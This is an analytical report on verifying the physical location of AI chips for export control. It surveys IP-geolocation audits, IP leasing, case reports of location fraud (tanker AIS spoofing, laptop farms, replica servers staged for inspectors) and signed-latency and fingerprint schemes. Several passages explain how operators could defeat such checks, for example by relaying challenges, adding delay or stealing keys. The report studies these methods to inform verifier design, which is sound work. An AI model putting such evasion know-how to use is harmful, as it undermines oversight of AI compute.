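The team suspected that the VPN companies had influenced the databases. They had no direct proof, but the disagreements between databases and companies followed no geographical pattern. They would expect this if a database's first entry for a new server was a guess based on the registry record, later replaced with information that the VPN company could control. A VPN company has a motive to influence the databases, because a customer who wants to watch another country's streaming service needs the database to list the server in that country more than they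 need the server to be there.

Later audits found the same thing. *ICLab* (2019), a paper on a platform for measuring censorship, reports that the VPN services it used advertised servers in 216 countries, but the platform's delay check could confirm servers in 55 of them. The check was deliberately strict and rejected about 10 per cent more servers than Weinberg and colleagues' method, so some of the unconfirmed claims may have been true.

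In the newest audit, updated in April 2026, Dowling and colleagues tested about 150,000 addresses belonging to 20 popular VPN services. They found that 17 of the services routed some traffic out through a different country from the one claimed. They never observed a server in 38 of the advertised countries. All the claims they could check were true for the other three services, Mullvad, IVPN and Windscribe.

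Dowling and colleagues work for a company whose database the result advertises, but some of their evidence is easy to check. A NordVPN server labelled "Bahamas" replied to a probe in Miami in 0.27 milliseconds. A signal in fibre covers about 54 kilometres in that time, round trip, so the server could be no more than 27 kilometres from the probe. The nearest Bahamian island is about 80 kilometres from Miami. Two services offered a location in Mogadishu, Somalia, but one's server was in Nice and the other's was in London.

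The audit also compared databases for 736 addresses where IPinfo's measurements contradicted at least one widely used competitor. The competitors' locations were typically about 3,100 kilometres from the measured one, and more than 5,000 kilometres away in 28 per cent of cases. Dowling and colleagues chose these addresses for the disagreement, so the figures show how large errors can be, not how common they are.

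Some VPN companies openly label such locations as virtual, and they can have defensible reasons for using them, such as avoiding countries where the authorities might seize a server. But these locations show that false entries can persist in commercial databases for many addresses, even when the companies make no special effort to hide the true location. Weinberg and colleagues point out that a VPN server sits between the tester and the landmarks, so a company could interfere with the timing. Companies had no particular reason to do so in 2018, because almost nobody checked where their servers were.

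The audits therefore show the least that someone could achieve by deliberately deceiving a verifier. They do not show how many chip operators would try, since VPN companies, unlike most data centres, sell the appearance of being elsewhere. The accuracy studies are also limited as evidence about deception, because a dishonest operator can look for an IP address whose listed location is wrong in a useful way, or cause such an error.

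### Leased addresses

An operator who wants addresses with a particular history can rent them. Unallocated IPv4 addresses have run out, so organisations with spare blocks lease them to others. *Sublet Your Subnet* (Du, Fontugne and colleagues, 2024) defines leasing as an arrangement in which the holder provides a customer with addresses but not an internet connection.

The customer rents a block of IP addresses directly from the holder or through a broker, and then needs a network to announce it. This can be the customer's own network or a cloud company's, as many cloud companies let customers bring their own addresses. The holder can publish a signed authorisation that names the network allowed to announce the block. This helps other networks reject hijacked addresses, but it does not specify a location. Once the announcements spread, traffic for the block goes to its new location.

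Du and colleagues illustrate this with a block of 256 addresses, part of a much larger block that belongs to GCI Network. The leasing platform IPXO manages the smaller block, and Google's network announces it. A database that relied on GCI Network's registry record would describe the holder rather than the customer.

The database entry changes only when one of its sources changes, for example when the holder or broker updates the registry record or the geofeed, a user sends a correction, or the database company's probes detect a change in reply times. Until then the old location remains, and websites may treat an honest customer as a visitor from the wrong country. The same delay would help a dishonest operator whose rented block already had a record in a permitted country. Even without an outdated record, a cooperative holder could publish a new geofeed naming the operator's desired location.

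Du and colleagues estimated that 47,318 IPv4 address blocks were under lease in April 2024. These made up 4.1 per cent of all announced blocks but only 0.9 per cent of the addresses, because leased blocks tend to be small. In a test on known cases, 98 per cent of the blocks their method identified as leased were correct, but it missed 18 per cent of the leased blocks, so the true total may be higher. Li, Xu and Chung applied the same approach over a longer period in *The Threat Landscape of IP Leasing in the RPKI Era* and found that the number of leased blocks rose from about 35,000 to 45,000 between 2021 and 2025.

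Most of these customers lease for ordinary business reasons, but leasing also appeals to people who want to change addresses often. Du and colleagues report that VPN companies lease blocks for short periods to get around streaming services' filters, and that leased addresses were five times more likely than others to be involved in abuse. Degen, Du and colleagues (2025) note in *From Scarcity to Opportunity* that malicious users can move quickly from one leased block to the next to evade security measures.

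IP addresses can move long distances, as they have during the war in Ukraine. Madory's *Exodus of IPv4 from War-torn Ukraine* examines blocks of addresses that Ukrainian providers used to announce and that Western providers and cloud companies now announce. The total number of addresses announced by Ukrainian providers has fallen by 20 per cent since February 2022. Kentik, where Madory works, attributes much of the decline to providers leasing out addresses to pay for keeping their networks running.

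Krebs on Security (2025) traced where some of these blocks went. Trinity, a provider in Mariupol, went offline during the siege of the city in March 2022, and its addresses later appeared in more than 50 networks around the world. More than 1,000 of them appeared on the network of the US company AT&T. Nearly all the ranges that Madory identified now belong to commercial proxy services, which let customers route their traffic through somebody else's address.

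Correcting a record can be difficult even when all the parties are known. Beverly and colleagues gave IPXO a list of 10 leased blocks from the African registry. Their measurements placed five in the region covering Europe and the Middle East and five in the Asia-Pacific region. IPXO asked its customers, then corrected the records for two blocks. The customers disputed the finding for another two, even after the researchers supplied traceroutes and further delay measurements, and IPXO could not get confirmation for the other six.

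Leasing explains only part of the mismatch between the records and the machines' actual locations. Of the African blocks where the registry's region and the holder's address matched but the machines were elsewhere, 43 per cent appeared in Du and colleagues' list of leased blocks. The figure was 13 per cent for the North American registry and zero for the Latin American one.

Leasing companies also publish locations on a large scale. Gasser and Beverly found that a geofeed from one such company, Larus, listed 6,747 blocks in 114 countries. Nearly all the blocks came from the African registry, but only two of that registry's records linked to the file, so a database company that follows RFC 9632 would ignore most of the entries. Larus' file accounted for 429 of the 1,249 cases in which geofeeds listed different countries for the same block.

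### What inexpensive checks can still catch

The best argument for still using IP geolocation is that it takes almost no extra work and some dishonest operators are careless. Any remote check requires an internet connection to the chip, so the verifier can record the sender's address at the same time. Public routing tables show which network announces that address. A traceroute or a few timed test messages can show whether the country listed for the address is plausible.

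Beverly and colleagues checked the recorded regions of internet addresses by sending each address three test messages from each of 20 measurement points around the world. They used the fastest reply to work out every region where the machine could be, and reported a mismatch only if the recorded region was not one of these. They gave the African registry 106 blocks of addresses that failed this test. Its staff already knew about 96 of them, and said that 77 broke the registry's rules and 19 were acceptable. The staff had not known about the other 10, which could have been violations or acceptable.

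More probes would find more mismatches. A commercial company repeated the test with its own network of over 800 servers. Among the IPv4 blocks that both networks tested, only the company found 74 per cent of the detected mismatches, so the original study's count is an underestimate.

False alarms are the main drawback. If the gateways of honest chip operators resembled Leung and Gasser's servers, the less accurate databases would place roughly 350 to 440 of every 1,000 in the wrong country, and even IPinfo's would misplace about 43. A verifier should therefore not treat a database mismatch as proof of smuggling. It would be better to measure reply times to the address first, which would clear many honest operators, and then ask any operator not cleared to explain the mismatch.

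A matching address is much weaker evidence than a mismatch, because a careful smuggler would produce a match just as an honest operator would. The check works only against people who do not prepare for it. For example, if an operator moved a server from Singapore to Shenzhen and connected it to a local provider without using a gateway, the chip's next message to the verifier would come from a Chinese provider's address.

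## Case reports of operators who falsified location

Faking a location takes money and effort and adds to an operator's legal risk. Court records and satellite images show that some people with a motive do it anyway, though the clearest cases involve oil tankers and remote workers, not AI chips.

Case reports can establish that a method of deception works in practice and that somebody thought it worth using. They can't be used to estimate how often operators falsify location, because nobody knows how many had the same motive but reported honestly, or how many lied and weren't caught. The reports include only schemes that were caught, so they probably over-represent careless ones.

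### Tankers that broadcast false positions

Large ships carry an automatic identification system (AIS), a radio tracker that broadcasts the ship's position and identity to other vessels. The position normally comes from the ship's own satellite receiver, so the ship's operator controls it. Experts cited in Scientific American's *How Dark-Fleet Ships Use A Digital Trick to Disappear* say that "dark-fleet" ships, the tankers that carry sanctioned oil, frequently manipulate these broadcasts.

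The Skipper is a 333-metre tanker that the US Treasury sanctioned in November 2022, when it was named Adisa. *Analysis Shows Intercepted Oil Tanker Demonstrated Spoofing Activity* (2026), by SkyTruth, a group that monitors the environment with satellite images, reports three periods in 2025 when the ship broadcast false positions.

| Dates in 2025 | Position broadcast | Evidence that it was false | Cause, according to SkyTruth |
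|---|---|---|---|
| 5 July, for 33 minutes | Circling at an Iranian oil terminal | The position jumped suddenly | Outside interference |
| 5 to 9 July | North-west Persian Gulf, near Iraqi waters | A radar image showed no ship there, and a tanker-tracking firm placed the Skipper at Iran's Kharg Island | Very likely the operator |
| 27 October to 8 December | Adrift off Guyana | Satellite images, including one of the ship at a Venezuelan oil terminal on 18 November | Likely the operator |

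Between the second and third periods, the Skipper broadcast its position accurately while sailing to the Chinese coast and back. The operator apparently falsified the position only around the visits it wanted to hide. A chip verifier should therefore give little weight to a long record of true reports, because an operator can report honestly for months and start lying the day it moves the chip.

SkyTruth's evidence proves that the broadcasts were false but does not show how the operator falsified them. The operator could have fed false signals to the satellite receiver, or altered the receiver's output before it reached the AIS transmitter. A signature from a chip with its own receiver would prevent only the second method.

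A judge signed the warrant to seize the Skipper on 26 November, according to the U.S. Attorney's Office for the District of Columbia's *U.S. Unseals Warrant for Tanker Seized by Coast Guard*. The ship was still broadcasting a false position off Guyana at the time. The Coast Guard boarded it on 10 December. In a civil complaint summarised in the Justice Department's *United States Seeks Forfeiture of Oil Tanker and 1.8M Barrels of Crude*, the government alleges that the ship carried Iranian and Venezuelan oil in a scheme dating back to at least 2021, and that it spoofed its locations and flew false flags to hide this. The shipping news site gCaptain valued the cargo on board at about $150 million.

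A judge dismissed the forfeiture claim on 4 December 2026 (The Maritime Executive, *Court Dismisses US Forfeiture Claim for Oil Tanker Seized off Venezuela*, 2026). The ruling concerned whether the government had chosen the right court, not whether anyone had falsified the ship's position, and the government can appeal. By the time of the ruling, the owner had lost the use of the ship for a year, and the government had sold the cargo.

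Investigators could check the Skipper's reported position because a ship of that size in open water is visible from space. SkyTruth also noticed tracks that no real ship would follow. A chip sits under a roof, hidden from satellites, and is supposed to stay still, so its false position would be a single fixed point with no implausible track to notice. An inspector's visit may be the only independent way to check where the chip is.

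### Interference that the owner did not cause

The Skipper's 33 minutes of circling differ in kind from the weeks of false positions that followed. When interference comes from outside, the receiver's owner is a victim and may unknowingly report a false position. SkyTruth describes such interference as increasingly common, and it can affect a large area at once. Motallebighomi and colleagues mention an earlier episode in Shanghai in which spoofing was suspected of causing false positions on thousands of ships and other GPS devices.

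A wrong satellite position is weak evidence of dishonesty because interference can also cause one. A dishonest operator could therefore blame interference, and this excuse could be plausible, since in the Skipper's record genuine interference came only a few hours before the operator's own falsification. A verifier could test the excuse by checking whether other receivers near the registered site had trouble at the same time. Interference broadcast over the air usually affects nearby receivers too, while a false signal fed through a cable affects only the receiver connected to it.

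### Computers hosted for North Korean workers

North Korea earns money by placing IT workers in remote jobs at American companies under stolen or borrowed identities. The employer believes it has hired someone in the United States and sends a work laptop to an American address. A paid accomplice there connects the laptop to the internet, and the worker controls it from abroad. Investigators call a home that hosts many such laptops a laptop farm.

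An employer who looks up the laptop's internet address will correctly place the laptop in the United States, but would be wrong to conclude that the worker is sitting at it. A gateway can mislead a chip verifier in the same way.

Two prosecutions that ended in guilty pleas provide the best evidence. Christina Chapman hosted laptops at her home in Arizona, according to the IRS's *Arizona woman sentenced for $17M information technology worker fraud scheme* (2025). Kejia Wang and Zhenxing Wang, both from New Jersey, belonged to a larger group. The Justice Department's *Two U.S. Nationals Sentenced for Facilitating Fraudulent Remote Information Technology Worker Scheme* reports that Kejia Wang supervised at least five people who together hosted hundreds of computers at their homes. They connected the laptops to switches that let someone elsewhere use the keyboard, screen and mouse.

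| | Chapman | Kejia Wang and Zhenxing Wang |
|---|---|---|
| US companies deceived | 309 | More than 100 |
| Americans whose identities the scheme used | 68 | At least 80 |
| Revenue from the scheme | More than $17 million | More than $5 million |
| Equipment found in searches | More than 90 laptops | More than 70 laptops and remote access devices |
| Prison sentences | 102 months | 108 and 92 months |
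| Forfeiture ordered | About $285,000 | $600,000 |

The Wangs' scheme ran from about 2021 until October 2024, when investigators searched eight places in three states. In Chapman's case, a search in October 2023 found laptops with attached notes naming each laptop's employer and false identity. Neither agency reports that an employer's location check exposed the scheme.

Faking an American presence was also affordable. The two Wangs and four other hosts together received nearly $700,000, about 14 per cent of what the scheme earned. That money also paid for the Wangs' work setting up shell companies and bank accounts, so faking the location alone cost less.

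Prison sentences have not ended the practice. Greig (2026) reports in *Two arrested as DOJ takes down laptop farms* that officers searched more than 40 homes in Texas in September 2026 and seized 187 laptops and other devices. Prosecutors also charged two Americans with helping North Koreans earn more than $3 million from about 70 companies between 2019 and 2026. In 2025, law enforcement raided nearly 30 laptop farms in 16 states. These figures count only what investigators found, so a rise could mean more laptop farms or more searches.

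North Korean workers now respond to stricter checks by paying Americans to appear on camera, attend interviews and even give fingerprints, according to the FBI's latest warning, which Greig quotes. A chip operator could similarly pay someone in a permitted country to host a gateway or meet an inspector.

The comparison with chips is limited because an employer wants to locate a person, and a chip verifier the machine itself. The laptop really is where it appears to be, so even a perfect check of its location would have missed the fraud. In that respect the scheme resembles a customer in China using chips in Singapore over the internet.

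### Replica servers staged for inspectors

In March 2026, US prosecutors charged three men with conspiring to send American AI servers to China. Yih-Shyan Liaw is a co-founder of the server manufacturer Super Micro, Ruei-Tsang Chang was a manager in its Taiwan office, and Ting-Wei Sun was an outside contractor whom prosecutors call a "fixer". Super Micro is not a defendant.

According to the indictment, summarised in the Justice Department's *Three Charged with Conspiring to Unlawfully Divert Cutting Edge U.S. Artificial Intelligence*, the men arranged for a company in Southeast Asia to buy about $2.5 billion of servers in 2024 and 2025 and claim to be their final user. A logistics firm allegedly repacked servers in unmarked boxes and sent them to China. Prosecutors say at least $510 million of servers went there between late April and mid-May 2025 alone.

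The manufacturer's compliance staff still expected to find the servers in Southeast Asia. The defendants allegedly staged thousands of non-working replicas where the buyer was supposed to be storing the real servers, including at a rented warehouse that the manufacturer audited in August 2025. When the US Department of Commerce planned its own inspection, Sun and a broker allegedly reused some of the replicas, using a hair dryer to remove and attach labels and serial number stickers and then packing the replicas in the manufacturer's boxes. Avellar and Grunewald add that one defendant allegedly posed as an assistant from a local law firm during the inspection.

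Surveillance cameras recorded the relabelling, and prosecutors have published images from the footage. The Justice Department also describes what the group discussed in encrypted messages, but does not explain what first drew investigators' attention.

Sun pleaded guilty on 8 October 2026 to four counts, including conspiracies to violate export controls, smuggle goods and defraud the United States, according to AsiaOne's *Super Micro contractor pleads guilty in scheme to divert AI servers* (2026). The export control conspiracy charge carries up to 20 years in prison. Constantin's *Super Micro case 'fixer' pleads guilty to sending AI servers to China* (2026) reports that he is due to be sentenced in September 2027. Liaw has pleaded not guilty and has left the company's board, and Chang has not appeared in court. Sun's plea is strong evidence that the scheme took place, but the allegations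 against the other two men remain unproved.

This alleged deception relied on serial number labels, which anybody can copy or move, and involved no radio or network signals. A non-working replica cannot sign a fresh challenge, so a cryptographic test during the visit would have exposed it. Avellar and Grunewald recommend simpler precautions, saying inspectors should test whether the equipment works, check labels for tampering, and check the credentials of the people they meet against names submitted in advance.

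Testing whether a server works would not catch a better-prepared operator. A cheap working server with a false label could relay an inspector's challenge over the network to the real chip in China and return a valid signature. To rule this out, the inspector would need to disconnect the server from every network and send the challenge to the chip through trusted equipment.

A remote location check might not have been conclusive either. The buyer was supposedly keeping the servers in storage, so it could have said they were not responding because it had not installed them yet. But $2.5 billion worth of servers never coming online would have been a strong reason to send an inspector sooner and to insist on seeing some of them running.

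### No known case of a chip reporting a false position

There appears to be no public case of an operator falsifying an AI chip's reported position. This is weak evidence that operators would report honestly, because very few have had to report a chip's position to anyone who enforces export rules. Avellar and Grunewald list document checks and inspections among the methods already in use, and describe remote checks based on reply times as new to export control. In the Super Micro case, the manufacturer and the government collected evidence through documents and inspections, and the defendants allegedly falsified documents and staged an inspection.

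If governments begin to rely on location reports, smugglers will have a reason to falsify those too. Some may lack the skill, since relaying a satellite signal is harder than moving a sticker. The networks in the tanker and laptop cases also had alleged or proven links to governments, and a commercial smuggler may not have a government's resources. But the tools are cheap, and a group that could allegedly build thousands of replica servers can probably afford to hire someone who knows how to use them.

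## Theory and prototypes of signed latency measurement

In the tanker, laptop and server cases, people relied on evidence that the deceiving party supplied. A signed latency measurement relies less on such evidence. The verifier sends the chip a challenge that only that chip can answer, and times the reply on its own clock. The operator can delay the reply but cannot make it travel faster than light.

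### The exchange

A single check by a landmark, the verifier's trusted server, has four steps:

1. The landmark generates a fresh random challenge, sends it towards the chip and records the time.
2. The operator's network carries the challenge to the host computer, which passes it to the chip.
3. The chip signs the challenge with its secret key, and the host sends the signature back.
4. The landmark records when the signature arrives, checks it against the chip's public key and calculates the elapsed time.

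The chip does not need to determine its own location. According to IAPS, it also does not need an accurate clock, because the landmark's clock is enough for the measurement. The exception is a chip designed to restrict itself after going too long without a successful check.

According to a later implementation outline by IAPS, most AI accelerators cannot handle the network side of this exchange, so the host's CPU does it for them. The host should only relay messages that the chip has signed, and must not be able to copy or use the chip's key.

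Every timed reply has to include a new signature from the chip. If the chip signed only once, to open a connection, and the landmark then timed ordinary test messages, the landmark would measure the distance to whichever machine answered them. For the chip in Shanghai with a gateway in Singapore, it would measure the distance to the gateway.

The challenge must be a fresh random number so that the chip cannot sign it before it arrives. An operator who knew the challenge beforehand could get it signed early, which would make a distant chip seem close. The unauthenticated reference signals in 5G positioning have this weakness.

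### From time to distance

Let d be the straight-line distance from the landmark to the chip, and v the fastest speed at which a signal could cover it. The challenge takes at least d/v to arrive and the signature takes at least d/v to return. Detours, queues and the chip's own signing time add some further delay w. The landmark therefore measures a round-trip time T of

T = 2d/v + w

The verifier does not know w, but w cannot be negative. Setting it to zero gives the largest possible distance:

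d ≤ v × T / 2

In satellite positioning, the receiver's unknown clock error absorbs a relay's delay. But in signed latency measurement, any added delay increases the measured latency T and makes the chip appear farther away.

The speed v is about 200 kilometres per millisecond in optical fibre, and no signal can exceed the speed of light in a vacuum, about 300. If a chip answers a landmark in Singapore in 4 milliseconds, it is within 400 kilometres at fibre speed, or 600 kilometres if the operator might have a faster link than fibre. A chip in Hong Kong, about 2,580 kilometres away, would need at least 17 milliseconds to answer at the speed of light in a vacuum and almost 26 through fibre. The table adds Kuala Lumpur, about 300 kilometres from Singapore.

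| Reply time (ms) | Farthest distance, fibre (km) | Farthest distance, vacuum (km) | Rules out Kuala Lumpur? | Rules out Hong Kong? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 150 | Yes | Yes |
| 4 | 400 | 600 | No | Yes |
| 10 | 1,000 | 1,500 | No | Yes |
| 20 | 2,000 | 3,000 | No | Only at fibre speed |
| 30 | 3,000 | 4,500 | No | No |

Mainland China is some 2,000 kilometres from Singapore at its nearest, so the reply would have to arrive within about 13 milliseconds to rule out all of it, assuming the signal travels at the speed of light in a vacuum. Ruling out Johor Bahru is much harder, because even with a landmark 20 kilometres from the Malaysian border, the whole reply, including the signature, would have to arrive within 0.2 milliseconds at the speed of light in fibre.

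A quick reply proves that the chip is near the landmark, provided its key is still secret. Distance, a congested network, a busy chip or deliberate delay by the operator may all slow a reply, so a late one doesn't show where the chip is. IAPS gives an average round trip of about 356 milliseconds between Seoul and Shanghai, slightly longer than the 349 milliseconds between Seoul and Bratislava, although Bratislava is about nine times as far from Seoul. If a reply takes more than about 200 milliseconds, the chip could be anywhere on Earth, even assuming that signals travel no faster than light in fibre.

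A VPN changes the address the verifier sees, but it does not help a smuggler here because the detour can only add to the reply time. The operator can add delay to widen the region where the chip could be, but AI Frontiers points out that a suspiciously wide region could itself alert a regulator.

### Several landmarks

With several landmarks, the chip must be where all their circles overlap, as in Weinberg and colleagues' tests of VPN servers.

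A second landmark is most useful when it is on the far side of the chip from the place the verifier wants to rule out. Suppose a chip in Singapore answers a local landmark in 4 milliseconds, which leaves Kuala Lumpur possible. A landmark in Kuala Lumpur could never exclude that city, because a response time only limits how far the chip can be from the landmark. Jakarta is about 900 kilometres from Singapore and nearly 1,200 from Kuala Lumpur. If the chip also answered a landmark in Jakarta in 10 milliseconds, which would take an unusually direct route, it would be within 1,000 kilometres of Jakarta at fibre speed and so could not be in Kuala Lumpur.

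In IAPS's implementation outline, the first landmark passes the chip's address to other landmarks within range of the chip's claimed location. Each landmark typically takes 20 measurements and uses only the fastest, because it contains the least extra delay and so gives the smallest circle that must contain the chip. The operator has to let these messages through its firewall, which would normally block them.

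Many published methods estimate a likely distance as well as a maximum. In the outline's calibration method, landmarks at known places time messages to one another. The method then fits a curve of distance against delay that lies above about 95 per cent of the observations. The curve accounts for the detours of ordinary internet traffic and gives smaller circles. O'Gara and colleagues describe another approach, which uses past measurements to calculate how probable each location is for each landmark, then picks the location with the highest combined probability.

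These estimates are more precise than those based on the physical limit, but easier to manipulate because they depend on the operator's connection behaving like the ones used for calibration. An operator who adds delay can therefore shift the estimated position as well as enlarge the possible region. IAPS cites 2010 work in which Gill and colleagues used added delay to move an estimated position by up to 1,000 kilometres, with a 74 per cent chance of avoiding detection. A verifier can avoid this problem by treating each reply time only as a maximum distance, but can then only place the chip within a larger region.

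A smuggling check usually only needs to place a chip within a larger region. IAPS treats this as a separate problem, easier than finding a chip that could be anywhere. It expects at most several dozen landmarks to be enough, with a few on each continent far from restricted countries and more in East Asia, parts of South-East Asia and Eastern Europe.

### A chip in Tokyo or Shanghai

IAPS tested the idea on paper with real message times between data centres, supplied by the company WonderNetwork. In its example, a Japanese company buys a restricted chip and the nearest landmark is in Osaka. IAPS uses one-way times, so it multiplies them by the signal speed to get distance, without halving.

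| Where the chip really is | One-way time to Osaka (ms) | Farthest distance at fibre speed (km) | IAPS's conclusion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tokyo | 4.665 | 933 | Not plausibly in China |
| Shanghai | 24.24 | 4,848 | China cannot be ruled out, so investigate |

The chip in its reported location passes the test, while the smuggled chip fails. The Tokyo circle also covers part of North Korea, but IAPS considers a reply from there in under 5 milliseconds extremely unlikely because the country's connections are poor.

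The result depends on the assumed signal speed. At the speed of light in a vacuum, the Tokyo chip's reply time is consistent with a distance of up to about 1,400 kilometres from Osaka. Shanghai is about 1,360 kilometres from Osaka, so the check cannot rule out Shanghai, and the chip would fail even though it is in Tokyo. Its reply is slow because ordinary traffic between Tokyo and Osaka takes more than twice as long as it would through a straight fibre.

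IAPS suggests, based on "a moderate amount of experimentation" with real response times, that a vacuum-speed limit might fail more than half of honest chips. It gives no data, so the figure is only a rough warning. The rate would also depend heavily on where the landmarks are. For example, a landmark in Tokyo that got a reply in 2 milliseconds would place the chip within 300 kilometres even at vacuum speed, far from any part of China.

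The case study uses message times between ordinary servers. The time an AI chip takes to sign would come on top of them.

### Published accuracy

The best-known results come from research on locating internet servers. According to the IAPS outline, *VerLoc* (Kohls and Diaz, 2022) achieved a median error under 100 kilometres in Europe with 80 landmarks drawn from a network of 3,500 machines. The outline reports similar precision in the United States for *BFT-PoLoc* (Sheng, Sevani and colleagues, 2024) with 450 landmarks. BFT-PoLoc is designed to stay accurate when some landmarks give false results. Half of the errors are larger than the median, so verifying a location near a border would also require knowing the worst-case errors.

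Alpay and Alpay (2026) report the closest published test on AI hardware in *Unprivileged Topology Certificates for Cloud GPU Attestation*. They rented GPUs from cloud providers and checked whether the machines were where the providers claimed. They used the speed of light in fibre to draw circles around public measurement points, mostly from RIPE Atlas, a worldwide network of small probes. They also checked whether the measurements would rule out 11 decoy sites elsewhere in the world.

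| Rented machine | Measurement points | Result | Decoys ruled out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claimed to be in Sofia | 30 | Smallest circle had a radius of 3,168 km | 9 of 11 |
| With an Nvidia V100 | 167 | Within 270 km of the claimed site | 11 of 11 |
| With an Nvidia B200 | 168 | Within 44 km of the claimed site | 11 of 11 |

Precision depended mainly on how close the nearest measurement point was. For the B200, one probe got a reply in 0.79 milliseconds, which gave a circle with a 79-kilometre radius. The smallest circle for the V100 had a radius of 298 kilometres. The Sofia test did not rule out even Reykjavik. The decoys were mostly on other continents, so ruling them out is weak evidence that the method would work near a border.

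A 169th probe, registered far from the B200, reported a reply in under a millisecond, which is impossible over that distance. Alpay and Alpay attributed this to a wrong registered location and discarded the probe because it contradicted the others. A verifier that relied on a single landmark with a wrong address would have had no other measurements to reveal the error.

For the B200, the probes timed a connection to an open port on the machine, not a reply the GPU had signed. A gateway could have answered them, so the test shows that a dense set of landmarks can locate a cooperative host to within tens of kilometres, but not that the GPU was at that location.

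### Prototypes on Nvidia chips

A working prototype of the full exchange exists for the H100. Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground* reports a successful demonstration with landmarks on Google Cloud Run, which runs customers' programs in Google's data centres. This suggests that a verifier could rent landmarks instead of building them, although it would have to trust the cloud company about where they are. In September 2026 Avellar and Grunewald still described the prototype as rudimentary.

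Nobody appears to have published how long an H100 takes to sign a challenge. This matters because each millisecond of signing time adds 100 kilometres to the upper limit on the chip's distance at fibre speed, or 150 at vacuum speed. The table shows how much time a chip in Singapore would have for signing if the messages to and from a local landmark took 1 millisecond in total.

| Place to rule out | Time left for signing, fibre speed (ms) | Time left for signing, vacuum speed (ms) |
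|---|---|---|
| Kuala Lumpur, 300 km away | 2 | 1 |
| Nearest part of mainland China, about 2,000 km away | 19 | 12 |
| Hong Kong, 2,580 km away | 25 | 16 |

If signing took 50 milliseconds, a simple distance limit could not rule out any of these places, even for an honest chip beside the landmark.

The verifier could subtract the signing time, but only the minimum it can be sure of. If a chip normally takes 50 milliseconds to sign and the operator can get it to sign in 40, subtracting 50 would hide 10 milliseconds of round-trip travel, or 1,000 kilometres of fibre each way. The chipmaker would have to measure the shortest time in which that model can sign, and design the chip so that the operator cannot reduce it. A signing function with a short, fixed duration would be best. Existing attestation features did not need one, because they are meant to establish a chip's identity and state,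 not its distance.

Nvidia has built its own version, an optional software update that it has demonstrated in private, according to The Standard's *Nvidia builds location verification tech that could help fight chip smuggling*. The update uses message delays together with the GPU's confidential computing features, which protect data during processing and can prove the chip's identity. Avellar and Grunewald add that the software times communication with servers run by Nvidia and will reportedly appear first on Blackwell chips, the generation after the H100. Neither version appears to have been publicly tested against an operator trying to cheat.

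### What latency evidence leaves open

Four limits apply even to a well-built scheme. A chip that is switched off cannot answer. Anyone who extracts a chip's secret key can have another device answer in its place. An unusually fast private link can make a chip seem closer than it is if the verifier assumes ordinary internet speeds, though no link can carry a signal faster than light travels in a vacuum. A compromised landmark can report false times, and IAPS cites work by Jiang and colleagues in which an attacker who controlled a third of the landmarks shifted an estimated position by about 700 kilometres.

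Stolen keys are the most serious of the four for the distance limit itself, because the landmark would correctly measure the distance to the wrong device. James Petrie of the Future of Life Institute told AI Frontiers that, according to Nvidia's documents, the secret key is on the chip itself, so removing it would take highly specialised tools. A government might have those tools even if smugglers lack them.

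One proposed defence is a stronger enclosure. In *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute*, Petrie, Aarne and colleagues (2025) describe a sealed unit that would contain the AI chip and a second processor for verification. If anyone tried to open it, the unit would erase the signing key, and could be set to disable the chip permanently. The design would need new hardware, and Petrie and colleagues expect early versions to compromise on security.

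### Fingerprints in place of keys

Tee and Happel propose identifying a GPU by the small physical differences that manufacturing leaves between chips of the same model, so that there would be no key to steal. Their test program makes the many processing units on a GPU race to read and increase a shared counter. The order in which the units reach the counter varies from chip to chip, and the program records that order as a fingerprint.

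The operator could save a fingerprint and send it again, so each check would need a new one. To produce different fingerprints, the program takes a seed, a number that changes which parts of each unit join the race and how long they wait. The manufacturer would record each chip's fingerprints for many secret seeds before sale. To check the chip later, a landmark would send an unused seed, compare the result with the record and time the reply.

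Tee and Happel tested the program on 24 rented Nvidia H200 GPUs, with two seeds and 10 runs per seed on each GPU. They treated eight of the 10 runs as the manufacturer's record and tried to match the other two to the right GPU. A single run identified the GPU correctly 98.8 per cent of the time (95 per cent confidence interval: 97.3 to 99.5). Taking the better match from two runs raised this to 100 per cent (98.5 to 100). In another test on eight GPUs, 16 different seeds produced clearly different fingerprints.

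The test is good evidence that H200s differ measurably, but the sample is very small compared with the hundreds of thousands of chips a real scheme would cover. The test also only picked the closest match from 24 known GPUs, whereas a verifier would know which chip was supposed to respond and would have to decide whether the match was close enough to exclude every other chip, including ones it had never recorded. Tee and Happel say they still need to establish whether fingerprints survive transport, restarts, ageing and changes in temperature.

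Alpay and Alpay offer some evidence on the stability of a different fingerprint, based on how long each part of a GPU takes to reach memory. On one RTX 5090 under full load, the pattern hardly changed over six hours. Their method also distinguished that GPU perfectly from an RTX PRO 6000, a different model, but they acknowledge that this does not show it could tell two GPUs of the same model apart.

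Running time is a bigger obstacle to using fingerprints for location. Each run of Tee and Happel's program takes about 2.9 seconds, and a signal could travel through 290,000 kilometres of fibre and back in that time. The verifier would have to subtract the running time almost exactly. A variation of 1 per cent is 29 milliseconds, enough to hide the round trip between Singapore and Hong Kong. Tee and Happel recognise that an operator might save that much time by optimising the program or running the chip faster than normal. Their experiment measured identification and did not test whether the running time was steady enough to show distance.

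Identifying the GPU and timing the network in separate exchanges would not prove where the GPU is. A machine near the landmark could answer the timing messages, and the real GPU, in another country, could produce the fingerprint a few seconds later. Alpay and Alpay argue that a fingerprint prevents this, and their certificate stores the fingerprint and the network times together, but the times come from a separate exchange with the host. To replace the signing key, a fingerprint would have to be part of the timed reply, and producing it would have to take either a few milliseconds at most or a longer time that the operator cannot shorten.

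## Assessments by the authors of chip location proposals

Since 2024, most people who have designed or judged chip location schemes have preferred to time a chip's signed reply rather than ask for its satellite position or look up its internet address. Some of their reasons are based on experiments, but others, including most of what they say about cost and deterrence, are informed guesses.

### The first comparisons

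A January 2024 report from the Washington think tank CNAS, by Aarne, Fist and Withers, addressed the broader question of how a chip could be used to prove anything to a distant party. In their plan, a chip's user makes a claim, for example about how much computation a training run used, and a trusted execution environment (TEE) backs it up. A TEE is a protected area inside the chip that shields data and programs from the host's software, so a verifier can trust that nobody has altered its output. This works better for claims about computation than for claims about location, because the chip does the computation itself but has to get its location from outside.

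IAPS compared the location methods themselves later that year. It objected to satellite positioning, and to methods based on Wi-Fi, phone masts or internet addresses, mainly because people with a motive have long manipulated them. For satellite positioning, it cited a road test in Chengdu in which Zeng and colleagues used a spoofer that cost little more than $200. For the network-based methods, it argued more generally that they depend on insecure protocols and infrastructure.

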